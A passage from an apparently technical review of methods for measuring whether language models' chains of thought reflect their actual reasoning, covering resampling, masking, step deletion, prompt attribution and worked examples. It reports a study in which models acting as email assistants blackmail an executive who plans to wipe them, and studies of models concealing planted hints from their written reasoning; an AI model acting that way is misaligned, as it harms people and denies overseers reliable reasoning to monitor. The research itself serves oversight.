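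The category is also too broad to show where a step's content came from. It includes details of the problem as well as facts and formulas from memory, so "The object falls 20 m" and "g = 9.8 m/s²" can receive the same label. An average over both cannot measure how much the model relies on memory.

### Masking a sentence

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including effects that pass through later sentences. To find direct links, Bogdan and colleagues masked one sentence at a time, blocking all attention to it so that later tokens couldn't draw information from it directly. They left the rest of the text unchanged. For each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. This gives a number for every pair of sentences, and the pairs with the highest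 numbers can serve as the arrows in a graph of measured dependence.

In the binary-digits chain, sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20, had strong links to two later sentences. In sentence 43 the model noted that 20 conflicted with 19, and in sentence 66 it explained the conflict by the leading zero. A reader who looked only at neighbouring sentences would miss such links.

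Masking and resampling agreed only loosely. Their sentence-to-sentence scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, graphs built with the two methods could differ in many of their arrows. Masking also gives the model an input unlike those in its training, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the masked sentence.

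The researchers also examined attention without blocking it. Some attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks received most of this attention, and computations received little. This fits the resampling results, although a sentence's position in the chain also affects how much attention it gets.

### Steps that can replace each other

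Suppose the model solves the falling-object problem twice. Calculation A uses v² = 2gh and gives 19.8 m/s. Calculation B finds that the fall takes 2.02 s and multiplies this by 9.8 m/s², which also gives 19.8 m/s. The model might assign these probabilities to that answer:

| Calculation A | Calculation B | Probability of 19.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.95 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.95 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.95 |
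| Removed | Removed | 0.30 |

Removing either calculation alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.65, so the two zeros don't mean that the model used neither.

Resampling has the same weakness, because a model that writes something else in place of A can still reach the answer through B. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with sentences or answers that have several sufficient causes.

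The true-thinking score is designed to detect such steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered. Both times, they compare the model's probability for its original answer, y, when the step is intact and when it is altered:

necessity = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

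sufficiency = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

true-thinking score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

If altering a calculation has the same effect as removing it, B has a necessity of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so its score is 0.325. A scores 0.65 because it has no earlier steps to alter and the researchers ask for the answer right after it, before B appears. In an online summary, Zhao and colleagues call B's role "or" because either the step or its context is enough. An "and" step contributes only together with its context, and the necessity test detects such steps.

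The researchers altered a step by adding a random offset, between −3 and 3, to its numbers, or deleted the step if it had none. They tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and counted a step as "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. On harder competition problems, the steps of one 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

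About 12% of self-verification steps in one small model and 21% in another also scored close to zero, even though they looked like careful checking. In some cases, the researchers altered the earlier steps and left in place a correct check that contained what the model needed, but the model didn't use it and gave a wrong answer.

Low-scoring steps were often dispensable. With one 120-billion-parameter model, the researchers could remove the lowest-scoring half of the steps and keep most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly did damage. They also trained a smaller model on 300 chains shortened in this way. Its average chain fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper gives the reduction as 66%, but these figures make it 33%.)

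A step can score low even when the model uses it. If an offset changes "So v² = 392" to "So v² = 394", a model that uses the altered number still gets 19.8 m/s after rounding. Requiring an immediate answer can also hide a step's role. In calculation B, the line that gives the time as 2.02 s may score close to zero because the model can't do the remaining multiplication without writing it out, even though its next line depends on that time. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and say that it may miss some causal paths.

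### Deleting single steps from leading models

The true-thinking score requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs only the answers. They had 16 models answer questions step by step, deleted one sentence, and asked for the answer again with the question and the other sentences in view. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer necessity. They also supplied each sentence alone with the question, and call the share that gave the original answer sufficiency. Their combined score is

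necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

The results varied widely, as these examples show.

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Medical questions | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | School word problems | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | School word problems | 92.5% | 6.7% |
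| o4-mini | Sentiment of reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The Claude figure comes from 486 medical questions, and the model answered 93.4% of them correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 24.4% on the medical questions, so Claude's low figure doesn't hold for leading models in general.

Basu and Chakraborty call a chain decorative if it adds little accuracy and deleting single steps seldom changes the answer. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of word problems correctly without a chain and 96% with one, yet deleting any single step seldom changed the answer. They call this scaffolding and conclude that the steps are interchangeable.

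Another explanation is that later sentences repeat the results of earlier ones. In the original four-line falling-object chain, deleting g = 9.8 leaves the value in the calculation, and deleting v² = 392 leaves the answer in the final line. If the final line is deleted, the model can still take the square root of 392. Deleting any one line may therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used every line to write the next. The test measures whether the model can reach the answer without a sentence once the rest of the chain is written, which doesn't show whether it needed that sentence while writing the chain.

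The sufficiency test doesn't establish that a sentence led to the answer, because the model can still read the question. A model that can judge a film review without reasoning will give the same answer whichever sentence accompanies the review.

Basu and Chakraborty's answer to the redundancy objection reads an inequality backwards. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a review, which is implausible. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and calculations A and B show that two are enough.

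A further experiment gives better evidence about redundancy. The researchers wrote 100 reviews with a single clue to the sentiment and 100 with conflicting clues, such as bad acting but a beautiful story. Claude's necessity rose from 3% to 35%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 28%. Single steps mattered more when they carried different information, so low necessity on ordinary reviews may partly reflect how easy those reviews are.

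The high scores also call for caution. With only two possible sentiments, random guesses would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini's answers matched in only 1.6% of the sufficiency tests, possibly because the software could not find an answer in many of its replies. In another task, an early version of the software misread Claude's answers, and fixing it lowered the measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

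### Cases where a mistake raises confidence

If researchers change a step and also remove everything after it, later sentences can't repeat its result. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this and measured the change in the model's confidence. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The margin, m, is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

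NLDD = 100 × (m with the intact chain − m with the corrupted chain) ÷ |m with the intact chain|.

NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. To make models comparable, Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels out of this formula.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 examples per task. The table shows the average NLDD for logic puzzles about invented creatures and for school word problems. All three models got at least 99% of the answers right with intact chains.

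| Model | Logic puzzles | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

On the logic puzzles, corrupting the chain made Gemma more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the chain distracted it. But the score of −52.5 shows that the chain strongly affected the output, since a model that ignored its chain would score close to zero. The form of the corruption may have helped raise Gemma's confidence. It changed statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative statement could push the model towards "false" on puzzles where that was the right answer.

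The researchers also looked for where in the chain corruption did the most harm, which they call the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through and suggest that later steps contribute little. But the positions they list range from 63% to 100%, and for two of the three models the peak on the logic puzzles was the last step. The design also can't separate the effect of the mistake from that of the missing steps. The researchers note that a low score may mean only that the steps before the mistake were already enough.

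### Models that repair their chains

Reasoning models often notice a damaged step and correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which the models could solve. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a chain on another subject. The model then wrote eight continuations, and it counted as having recovered if at least five reached the right answer.

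Recovery was almost perfect in most cases, though weaker in the smallest model and after early changes. The models often wrote "Wait" and questioned the new text. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. This share jumped after most changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from a wrong step also lengthened the chains of eight of the nine models, by an average of 9% to 32%.

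A model that questions a false step and corrects it has taken that step into account. But if the researcher looks only at the final answer, the step appears to have had no effect.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted misleading steps into chains of thought for multiple-choice questions, then examined both the reasoning that followed and the answer. Some steps swapped the letters of the options, and others put a mistake into the chosen option. They counted a response as faithful if the model explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion accordingly. On graduate-level science questions, each of the six models averaged between 46% and 58% faithful responses.

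The models responded more consistently to steps phrased as corrections to earlier reasoning. QwQ-32B responded faithfully 40% of the time when a step swapped the letters as part of ordinary reasoning, and 69% of the time when the step presented the same swap as a correction. But the test counts a model as unfaithful both when it ignores a step and when it corrects the step without saying so.

Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain so far, a change meant to be harmless, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the false or irrelevant insertions. The paraphrase had removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. After an early paraphrase, four models' chains were about 60% shorter. A change in the answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the facts in the altered text, because a change of style can also change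 the answer.

### Replacing steps with text the model would write

Inserted sentences are often unlike what the model would have written itself. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, another model added a correct step to the chain, and the original model still wrote "Wait" before accepting it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. In its main scenario, a model acts as a company's email assistant and reads that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair.

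The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's chain or from a different chain by the same model. All three had effects close to zero. The researchers then sampled many next sentences from the model itself and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. This may be partly because they fit the details of the situation better. Either way, a weak response to a handwritten edit doesn't show that that kind of thought doesn't affect the model.

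Resampling makes the text more natural, but the model can still restore what the researcher removed. Macar and colleagues therefore resample the sentence, check whether its content comes back later, and resample again wherever it does. The number of rounds needed to keep it out is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance using only runs from which the content is completely absent:

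importance++(S) = KL[ p(A′ | no sentence from that point on resembles S) ‖ p(A) ].

In the falling-object chain, ordinary resampling might remove g = 9.8 from step 1, but the value could return in step 3. The stricter measure would exclude that run if the similarity test recognised the value within the calculation. The measure couldn't detect a value that the model used without writing it down.

Across four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Plans had more influence. Removing the self-preservation statements hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, though a monitor that read "My survival takes precedence" might take it as the reason. Macar and colleagues don't claim that this rules out a self-preservation motive, since one could affect the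 model without appearing in the text.

The stricter measure accounts for a removed step that the model writes again, but not for a different step that leads to the same answer. If the model never writes calculation A in any form but still writes B, it reaches 19.8 m/s and A scores zero. To detect A's contribution, a researcher would also have to keep B out of the chain.

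## Comparing what the text says with what the model uses

Arrows between the steps of a chain can come from reading the text or from experiments on the model. If the chain is faithful and both methods work well, the two sets of arrows should mostly match. Several groups have applied both methods to the same chains, and the two sets often match poorly.

### Masking scores and the nearest steps

Lee and colleagues tested whether masking could recover the arrows their judge models had drawn from the text. They used Bogdan and colleagues' method, which hides one step from the model and measures how much its predictions for each later step change. The chains came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training in long reasoning. Both answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

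The researchers used the masking scores to predict which pairs of steps had a written arrow. The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that doesn't use the model and links each step to the nearest one, two, three or more steps before it. This was true of both models on both sets of questions, so the distance between steps seems to account for most of the agreement between the scores and the arrows.

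Nearby text affects a model's predictions even when it supplies no premise. The previous sentence, for example, sets the notation, grammar and topic, so hiding it makes the next words harder to predict. Written arrows also tend to link nearby steps, because a chain usually uses a result soon after deriving it. Since both measures favour nearby steps, they will agree to some extent even if they have nothing else in common.

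The instructions for drawing the arrows probably strengthened this effect. Lee and colleagues told the judge in its prompt that the sources of a step are usually close to it, except for restatements and for claims that support or contradict earlier ones. A judge following these instructions may choose a nearby step over an equally plausible distant one, which would make the nearest-step rule match the judge's choices more often.

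Lee and colleagues also examined 30 pairs of steps that had masking scores in the top 0.01% but no written arrow. An annotation error explained seven. The other 23 had either no connection in the text or only an indirect one. The indirect pairs are not necessarily disagreements. Readers of the falling-object chain draw no arrow from g = 9.8 to the answer, because g affects the answer through v² = 392. But hiding g = 9.8 also changes the model's activations at the line v² = 392, which can change its prediction of the answer.

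### Correcting for distance

One remedy is to compare each pair of sentences only with other pairs that are equally far apart. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in a single round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, and the model had to work out which one from the record of recent rounds.

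The researchers removed one sentence of the chain at a time and calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions for each later sentence with and without it. They then adjusted for distance:

relative effect of sentence i on sentence j = KL(i → j) ÷ average KL for all pairs in the same chain that are j − i sentences apart.

They drew an arrow only if the relative effect was at least 8. Suppose the average divergence in one chain is 0.5 for neighbouring sentences and 0.01 for sentences 30 apart. Two neighbours with a divergence of 1.0 have a relative effect of 2 and get no arrow, while two sentences 30 apart with a divergence of 0.1 have a relative effect of 10 and get one.

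In a round against an opponent that always cooperated, the graph was densest where the model was working out the opponent's strategy. The model read the record several times, and each reading alone was enough to support its conclusion. A simple sequence of steps then led to the decision to defect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not compare these arrows with ones drawn by readers, so it is unclear whether their correction would improve the match that Lee and colleagues found.

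The correction can also remove real links. If almost every step rests on the one before it, the average for neighbours is high and no pair of neighbours stands out. The largest of n divergences can also be at most n times their average, so no link can reach a threshold of 8 at a distance where the chain has fewer than eight pairs. The falling-object chain has only three pairs of neighbours, so its graph could not have any arrows. The method is better suited to finding unusual links in a long chain than to drawing its full graph.

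### Recognising the steps that matter

Picking out the steps that matter most is easier for a reader than saying what each step rests on, but Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that it is hard too. In one chain about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important. The earlier one had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer, while the later one exposed a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

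The researchers measured a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step).

The final answer here is the one the original chain reached, whether right or wrong. To estimate the probabilities, they had the model finish the chain 50 times from each step. If 60% of continuations give 19.8 m/s before the model writes v² = 2gh, and 95% do so afterwards, the formula has an advantage of 0.35. A step that makes the final answer less likely has a negative advantage. KL divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used, is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish steps that make the answer more likely from steps that make it less likely.

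Fifty continuations give only rough estimates. In the worst case, comparing two neighbouring steps reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations from each step. Du and colleagues therefore pooled data from neighbouring steps. They assumed that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it caused a jump of more than 0.1.

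They checked this procedure by selecting consequential steps using half of the continuations and testing them on the other half, which confirmed 97–99% of the steps. The rate was only 10–36% when they tested each step separately, so any graph of measured dependence that relies on single-step comparisons with few samples may be unreliable. However, pooling can credit a gradual change to a single step.

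Du and colleagues applied the procedure to small Qwen models' chains of thought on mathematics problems. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in chains from the smallest model with its long-reasoning mode off. They then asked four judge models to rate every step's advantage based on the text.

The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every consequential step ranks above all the others and about 0.02 for a random ranking. Because the labels contain sampling noise, even a ranking by the true advantages would score below 1. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from five of the datasets and 0.080 on problems from a sixth, about a ninth and a sixth of the respective ceilings.

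The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, training them on the measured probabilities for 80% of the data from the five datasets. The table gives the results on the remaining 20%.

| | Chains with wrong answers | Chains with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

In chains with wrong answers, the stronger critics were reliable when they were most confident. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated highest, 55–60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of 61–62%. In chains with right answers, the figure was only 8–16%, against a ceiling of 72%. Larger critics did little better than the smallest.

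Part of the success on wrong answers may come from a shortcut, since the consequential step in those chains is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to recognise. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the step that leads to a right answer.

A low score doesn't show that the chains were unfaithful. Advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't in the text. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. If the model always writes v² = 392 after the formula, that line leaves the probability of 19.8 m/s unchanged, even if the model needs the line to reach that answer. So a reader can be right to draw an arrow from v² = 392 to the answer even though the line has zero advantage.

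Du and colleagues also found that, in the smallest model, the share of chains likely to reach the right answer from every step, including the first, rose from 24% to 61% with long reasoning switched on. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But they estimated these probabilities by letting the model finish its reasoning. A high probability at the start therefore shows that the model reliably gets the answer, but it may still need to write out the calculation.

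Advantage can also show when the prompt has largely determined the answer. The researchers gave the smallest model 100 personal stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the chains had at least one consequential step. When they added to the prompt that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. Even a step that mentions the expert may have no advantage, because the hint has already influenced the model by the time it writes that step.

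### Splitting a step's dependence in two

Liu and colleagues combine written and measured dependence in a single score. They had models write solutions in marked steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. A judge model then identified which earlier steps each step follows from, and these links form what they call a semantic reasoning graph.

Next, they calculated the model's predictions for every token of a step, given three amounts of earlier text. The table shows these for the last line of the falling-object chain, v ≈ 19.8 m/s.

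| Version | Text available to the model | For v ≈ 19.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full | prompt and all earlier steps | prompt and steps 1–3 |
| Parents | prompt and the step's parents | prompt and v² = 392 |
| Prompt only | prompt | prompt |

In each version, the model also has the part of the current step that precedes the token. The score compares the three sets of predictions, adding up the KL divergences over all the tokens in the step:

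D1 = sum of KL(full ‖ parents)

D2 = sum of KL(parents ‖ prompt only)

unfaithfulness = D1 ÷ (D1 + D2).

D2 measures how much the written premises change the model's predictions, and D1 measures how much the other earlier steps change them further. Suppose D1 is 0.4 and D2 is 1.6 for the line v ≈ 19.8 m/s. Its unfaithfulness is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.2, so a fifth of its measured dependence is on text that a reader would not count as a premise. To score a whole chain, Liu and colleagues add up D1 and D2 over all the steps before dividing.

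One example problem is to find the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. The model rearranged the equation, found that it describes a circle of radius 5, and gave the area as 25π.

| Step | Parent | D1 | D2 | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rearrange the equation | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2. Complete the square | step 1 | 0 | 63.6 | 0 |
| 3. Find the radius | step 2 | 3.77 | 25.0 | 0.131 |
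| 4. Calculate the area | step 3 | 2.77 | 39.8 | 0.065 |
| Final answer | step 4 | 0.000001 | 4.17 | 0.0000003 |
| Whole chain | | 6.54 | 133 | 0.047 |

Step 2 scores zero by definition. Its parent is the only earlier step, so the full version and the parents version are the same text, and the score can't detect a hidden dependence at that step.

The definition can also make a harmless step look completely unfaithful. A step with no parents always has a D2 of 0, so any effect of earlier steps gives it a score of 1, the highest possible. In the falling-object chain, the model recalls the formula v² = 2gh, and the step has no parents. If the line g = 9.8 made the model slightly more likely to write the formula in that form, the step would score 1, although the chain leaves out nothing important.

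The written graphs seem fairly stable. When three judge models drew graphs for the same solutions, they agreed closely on the arrows, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. The average unfaithfulness of a whole chain ranged only from 0.19 to 0.21, depending on the judge. These solutions were supposed to have three to ten marked steps, and judges may agree less on a chain with hundreds of sentences.

### Planted answers and outlines

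To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave a model extra information and told it not to reveal that information in its response. In one condition, the prompt included the model's earlier answer and a claim that an expert had confirmed it. In another, the prompt included an outline of the model's earlier solution. The researchers expected the planted answer to raise the unfaithfulness of the answer step, and the outline to raise that of the whole chain. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

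| Questions | Answer step, without and with planted answer | Whole chain, without and with planted outline |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.0314 → 0.0501 | 0.1765 → 0.1892 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH-2) | 0.0293 → 0.0621 | 0.1969 → 0.2051 |
| Combining several facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 0.0545 → 0.0773 | 0.2597 → 0.3284 |

The planted answer did not raise the score for the whole chain, and the outline raised the answer step's score less than the planted answer did, so the score rose mainly where the researchers expected. In the circle example, the planted answer raised the answer step's unfaithfulness from almost zero to 0.125. The model still wrote four valid steps with the same graph, so a reader could not have detected the hint from the chain.

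It is less clear why the score rises. All three versions of the text include the prompt, which contains the planted answer, so neither D1 nor D2 measures the hint's influence directly. But D2 may fall, because the written premises add less once the prompt gives the answer. If D1 stayed at 0.4 in the earlier example and D2 fell from 1.6 to 0.6, the score would double from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the model would depend no more than before on steps outside the written premises.

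For the same reason, the framework can't distinguish facts the model read in the prompt from facts it recalled. Suppose the falling-object prompt states that g = 9.8 m/s² and the model repeats this in its first step. The judge's instructions allow an empty list of parents for steps that follow from either the problem or general knowledge. The first step also has no earlier steps, so D1 and D2 are both 0 whether the model copied the value or remembered it. To find the source, a researcher would have to compare different prompts or change what the model knows.

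### Uncertainty and correctness

Liu and colleagues found that answer steps were more unfaithful when the model was less certain of the answer. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty was between 0.33 and 0.80 for every model and set of questions they tested. The unfaithfulness score for the whole chain showed no clear link with uncertainty about the answer. For steps further from the answer, the link between a step's unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about that step weakened and sometimes reversed.

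The link at the answer step may be partly an artifact of the measure. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.99 will often still do so after an unnecessary step is removed. If the probability is split almost equally between two tokens, a small change in the text can shift the probabilities and increase D1. A high score may therefore reflect uncertainty between tokens rather than a hidden premise.

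Faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness, so neither score is a reliable sign of a wrong answer. For the largest model, on each set of questions where wrong answers had more faithful answer steps than right ones, their chains as a whole were less faithful, and vice versa.

### Unfaithful chains or noisy instruments

Poor agreement between text and experiment could mean that models don't use their steps in the way the text presents them. But it could also come from errors in the graphs or the experiments. If the errors in two measures are random and independent, then

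observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose a written graph has a reliability of 0.8 and a set of masking scores has a reliability of 0.3. Even if the true dependences matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √0.24, or about 0.49.

Noise could well explain the mismatches in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Even their best judge often disagreed with human annotators about arrows, and masking agreed only loosely with resampling in Bogdan and colleagues' work. Inspecting 30 mismatched pairs made annotation errors a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out errors in the masking scores. The researchers also chose those pairs for their extreme scores, and odd effects of masking are most likely to show up in extreme scores. Their result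 shows that masking is a poor way to recover written arrows, but it is weak evidence that the chains are unfaithful.

Sampling noise is a much less plausible explanation for Du and colleagues' results, because the ceiling already accounts for it. On chains with right answers, the critics scored at most 0.10, while the ceiling was at least 0.51. This gap is probably real, but advantage and written dependence are different things, so even a faithful chain could show a large gap.

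The planted answers give the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers know what information the model was given and told to conceal. The rise on MATH, from 0.0314 to 0.0501, is also several times the standard error of either average. But the test doesn't show what produces the scores of ordinary chains. Some of the average of 0.18 on MATH may come from recalled facts without parents, or from the influence of earlier wording. Some may also come from the method, because the researchers hid a step by running the model on text with the step missing, which may disturb the model's predictions. To hide it properly, they would have to average over everything the step might have contained.

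The written graphs agreed with an experiment in one respect. Liu and colleagues removed every step that had no path to the answer in the graph and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set, and the largest fall was 3.3 points. Readers can apparently identify many steps that a model can do without. But models can often do without steps on the path too, so the result would be stronger evidence for the graphs if removing those steps lowered accuracy more.

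## Tracing steps to the user's prompt

Researchers test whether a step depends on something in the prompt by changing the prompt and seeing what happens to the step. They can delete part of the prompt to see how much the step depends on it. They can also add a hint that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

### Deleting sentences from the prompt

A sentence in the prompt can support a step without having led the model to write it. A sentence the model misreads can also cause it to write something false that nothing in the prompt supports. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for supporting text corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. This distinction matches the one between written and measured dependence.

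The simplest contributive measure is the leave-one-out score. The researcher deletes one sentence from the prompt, keeps the steps that the model has already written, and compares the probability of the next step:

leave-one-out score = ln P(step | whole prompt) − ln P(step | prompt without the sentence).

Suppose the model writes v² = 392 with a probability of 0.95 when the prompt gives the height of 20 m, and 0.05 when the height is deleted. The height's score is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Scoring every sentence in a 100-sentence prompt this way takes 100 deletions. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that take less compute, such as calculating the scores with a smaller model, but smaller models match the original model's scores less closely.

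If the prompt gives the height twice, deleting either sentence changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with such duplicates by considering every combination of sentences. For a prompt of d sentences, let V(S) be the log probability of the step when the prompt contains only the sentences in the set S. The Shapley value of sentence i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [V(S and i) − V(S)].

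The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the sentences, exactly those in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount a sentence adds when a researcher builds the prompt one sentence at a time in random order. With the duplicated height, whichever copy comes first adds 2.94 and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a value of 1.47.

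An exact calculation needs every possible subset of the prompt. For 98 sentences, that is about 3 × 10²⁹ prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, instead tries a few random subsets and fits a simple formula to the results. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, runs the model on what is left, and records the probability P of the original statement. It then converts P to ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits

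ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. The weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fitting method, called Lasso, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which pushes most weights to zero. This suits prompts in which only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

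Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models that answered questions and summarised news. Using 32 subsets, it identified influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out scores did. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A sum of separate weights can't represent duplicates properly. If the two copies of the height are the only sentences that matter and the penalty is negligible, the best-fitting weights are 2.94 each. The formula then predicts a probability of 0.81 when one copy is present, but the true probability is 0.95. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the formula on subsets that weren't used to fit it. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Without "Charlie lives in New York", the "he" in the next sentence may refer to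 someone else.

### Influence that passes through earlier steps

All these scores are computed with the earlier steps in place, so they measure direct influence. If a researcher deletes the height but leaves v² = 392 in the chain, the model will still write v ≈ 19.8 m/s, so the height scores about zero for the answer even though the answer depends on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. The prompt has little direct influence on the age, because the response already contains the year.

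Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover such indirect influence by chaining scores together. Their method, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model writes, including sentences from the chain. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the arrows into each step add up to 1. (Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph, but it links pieces of text rather than features inside the network.) The falling-object chain might have these weights, leaving out the mass:

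| Influence on | Question | Height | g = 9.8 | v² = 2gh | v² = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 9.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| v² = 2gh | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |
| v² = 392 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| v ≈ 19.8 m/s | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

To find the total influence of the height on the answer, multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths. The path through v² = 392 alone gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The path that also passes through g gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the one through the formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. The total is 0.495, although the direct influence is zero. If A is the matrix of all the weights, the totals for every pair are

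Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths with that many arrows.

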